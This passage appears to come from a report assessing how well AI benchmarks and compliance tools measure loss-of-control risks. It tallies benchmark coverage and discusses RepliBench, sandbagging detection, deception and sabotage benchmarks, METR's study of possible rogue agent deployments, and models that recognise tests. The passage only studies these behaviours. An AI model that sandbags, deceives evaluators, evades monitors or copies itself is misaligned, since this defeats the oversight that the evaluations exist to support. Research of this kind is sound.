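| BBQ | Questions that probe for social bias | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| Big Bench Hard | A mixture of difficult tasks | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions written by experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 790 |

The researchers had 194,955 questions to classify, so they used a language model as the judge. First, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Using a version of the Code's list, they recorded which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities each question tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample.

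Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It then labelled all 194,955 questions.

Across the six benchmarks, an average of 61.6% of relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Each benchmark has equal weight in these averages, so MMLU does not dominate the result. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a question can count under several categories. The raw counts show the gaps more clearly.

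| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Resisting changes to goals or seeking power | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
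| Automated AI research | 0 |

The researchers also grouped these subjects under the Code's four main risks and found 844 questions relevant to loss of control, or 0.4% of the total. Of these, 813 came from the misalignment category and 31 from elsewhere. The total overstates the coverage because most of the misalignment questions tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model can explain those theories and still ignore an instruction to stop.

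#### How much the selection explains

The choice of these six benchmarks made the zeros almost inevitable. A multiple-choice question gives a model no opportunity to evade a monitor or copy itself to a server. MMLU alone supplied 59% of the questions, and it was designed to measure knowledge.

The choice of benchmarks also affected the count for weapons. Prandi and colleagues found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, but their six benchmarks did not include SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that their own review lists as in use at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

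They defend the choice by saying they wanted to examine what developers publicly reported, not every test in existence. They knew that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research ran specialised evaluations, often confidentially, but argue that tests outside the public system of accountability don't close the gap. That is a fair argument about public evidence in 2025. A regulator could not have used those six benchmarks to assess loss of control.

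But Prandi and colleagues go too far in *Bench-2-CoP* when they conclude that no established methods exist for detecting self-replication. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing leading models on RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication skills, in the quarter the paper came out, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes the results.

The dominance of hallucination also calls for caution. The judge put 88,648 MMLU questions in that category, largely because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. But a student who gets an anatomy question wrong has usually just forgotten the answer. A stricter definition would reduce hallucination's share of the benchmarks, but they would still contain nothing on evading oversight.

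Gemini's good agreement with the experts doesn't show that it would recognise a question on self-replication, because the 597 sample questions probably included few or none. But the judge's accuracy matters less here, because to be wrong it would have had to miss a whole class of questions in which a model takes actions, and exam papers are unlikely to contain them.

#### A different selection

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, started with the Code's four risks and looked for public benchmarks to match. They found 19 they considered usable, including some for loss of control, and took 1,188 test items from them. Some of the 19 may be newer than Bench-2-CoP, but their work still confirms that the zeros in Bench-2-CoP describe only the six benchmarks it covered.

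Emmerson and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on the wording. They rephrased each item and placed it in a realistic setting, with instructions, documents and pressure to finish a task. Across all four risks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score fell from 72 on the original items to 52 in the realistic settings, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 86 to 91. When the researchers counted only each model's worst response to an item, the 18 models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A provider could therefore make the same model look fairly safe or rather unsafe, depending on how it combined the results.

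Their evidence on loss of control is still limited. They compared their AI judges' marks with human marks on only five loss-of-control responses, compared with about 50 for manipulation. They also acknowledge that some risks have better benchmarks than others, and that experts may disagree about which benchmark belongs under which risk.

### Tests for autonomy and deception in 2026

Most leading developers now test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They usually give the model tools and a task and record what it does, rather than asking it exam questions.

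RepliBench, for example, divides self-replication into the skills a model would need. In late 2025, the five best models in UK AISI's tests were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves to new machines and keeping access to them. UK AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to unprompted. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and says it is also experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

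Academic researchers have built benchmarks for deception itself. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) cites DeceptionBench, which covers deceptive behaviour in realistic scenarios, and SHADE-Arena, which tests both sabotage by AI agents and efforts to monitor it. Both benchmarks are much closer to the Code's concerns than anything in MMLU.

The most ambitious recent assessment is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The report examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored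 the models.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

This assessment covers much of what the exam benchmarks miss, because METR looked at the agents together with the safeguards around them. But it depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the release of its information, and could redact private details. METR also says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR discloses these limits, which helps readers judge the report, but a regulator would want firmer terms.

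#### Why the scores are hard to trust

Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls AI evaluation an immature field and reports that models' ability to recognise tests has eroded trust in some results. The paper drew on comments from more than 100 participants from 13 countries.

Public tests can also become less reliable when their questions end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. High scores may also reflect general ability rather than safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* cites research in which scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' overall capabilities. A company could then present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call "safetywashing".

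Using the score as a target could make it a worse measure. Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers that measured properties such as fairness or robustness, and 62 of them also tried to improve the measured score. Only a few advised developers on how to use such scores. If a company trained its agent until it stopped making false reports in a deception test, the score alone wouldn't show whether the agent had become more honest or had learned to recognize the test.

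Even an honestly obtained test score may not apply to the finished product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a company may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components it uses in practice. An agent that behaved well with access to one folder could have quite different opportunities to misbehave with access to the payroll.

#### What the standards specify

No published technical standard is known to specify a test for deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown. The Code of Practice comes closest. It requires providers to assess loss of control as part of what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "mandatory floor" for risk assessment, but lets them choose the evaluations. Emmerson and colleagues find the same gap in the Act, which requires providers to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify which technical tests would give meaningful evidence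 about them.

METR found "no established template" for its assessment of company agents. The Singapore Consensus still lists setting clear red lines and agreeing on practices for managing the risks of agents as work to be done. Developers and institutes therefore run these tests well ahead of the standards bodies, and each decides for itself which results are worrying.

### Inherited headings or the difficulty of measurement

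The missing tests have two plausible explanations. Researchers and drafters may have overlooked usable methods because the headings they inherited didn't require them, or they may have looked for a method and found nothing reliable enough. COMPL-AI provides some evidence for both.

Its treatment of human oversight favours the first explanation. Guldimann and colleagues excluded the principle because of the level at which they thought it applied, not because they had tried a test and found it inadequate. Seven months earlier, METR (2024) had already published relevant guidelines on testing AI agents, which advised testers to use the most capable version of a model and make sure it could use its tools properly. But those guidelines mainly covered how to bring out an agent's abilities, so they wouldn't have provided a ready-made test of whether it accepted correction.

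By contrast, the headings for explainability and privacy didn't produce useful tests. Explainability had a principle and a legal duty behind it, but the researchers still found no adequate tool for language models. Privacy had a benchmark, but it couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of the models, so they all got perfect scores.

Other compliance tools show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools, including COMPL-AI. Ten covered the Act's prohibited practices, and ten covered the classification of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of the articles from risk management to cybersecurity, including the one on human oversight. Most of the tools are questionnaires, which could have covered oversight without a benchmark. The study suggests that a few questions can't collect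 the evidence these duties require, such as how a company designed its oversight and what it logs. The difficulty of gathering evidence is therefore a likely cause of the gap, even where the law names the duty.

The later benchmarks don't show whether the headings or the available methods determined what was tested. Between COMPL-AI in 2024 and Emmerson and colleagues' work in 2026, the Code added a heading for loss of control while researchers were developing better tests, so either could explain the difference. RepliBench doesn't separate the two explanations either, because although the 2019 principles don't mention self-replication, the G7 had named it as a risk by October 2023. A comparison in which only the headings or only the methods changed would be better evidence.

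| Evidence to collect | Result favouring inherited headings | Result favouring measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat COMPL-AI's work with the same six principles and today's tests | Researchers still draw no model requirement from human oversight | They now include tests of whether models accept correction |
| Give two teams the same catalogue of tests, one with the 2019 headings and one with the Code's list | Only the team with the Code's list chooses tests for evading oversight | Both teams choose such tests, or both reject them as unreliable |
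| Read the minutes of standards committees | Members reject a test because no heading covers it | Members reject it because its results are unstable or don't predict behaviour in use |

The first comparison would be easy to run, since COMPL-AI's code and method are public. It would work best with researchers who hadn't seen the original result, because they might otherwise copy its interpretation of human oversight.

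For now, measurement problems explain more of the gap. They account for the failures under headings that already existed, and specialists in evaluating frontier models still distrust many of their own results. The headings probably had a smaller effect, influencing where researchers started looking and whether they treated control as a property of the model.

The lack of a reliable benchmark may justify leaving out a pass mark, but it isn't enough reason to leave out a test. ETSI already requires developers to test their models for security without setting a score they must reach. A standards committee could likewise require a developer to tell an agent to stop during a realistic task, repeat this a set number of times, and report how often it obeyed, although the result wouldn't prove that the agent was safe.
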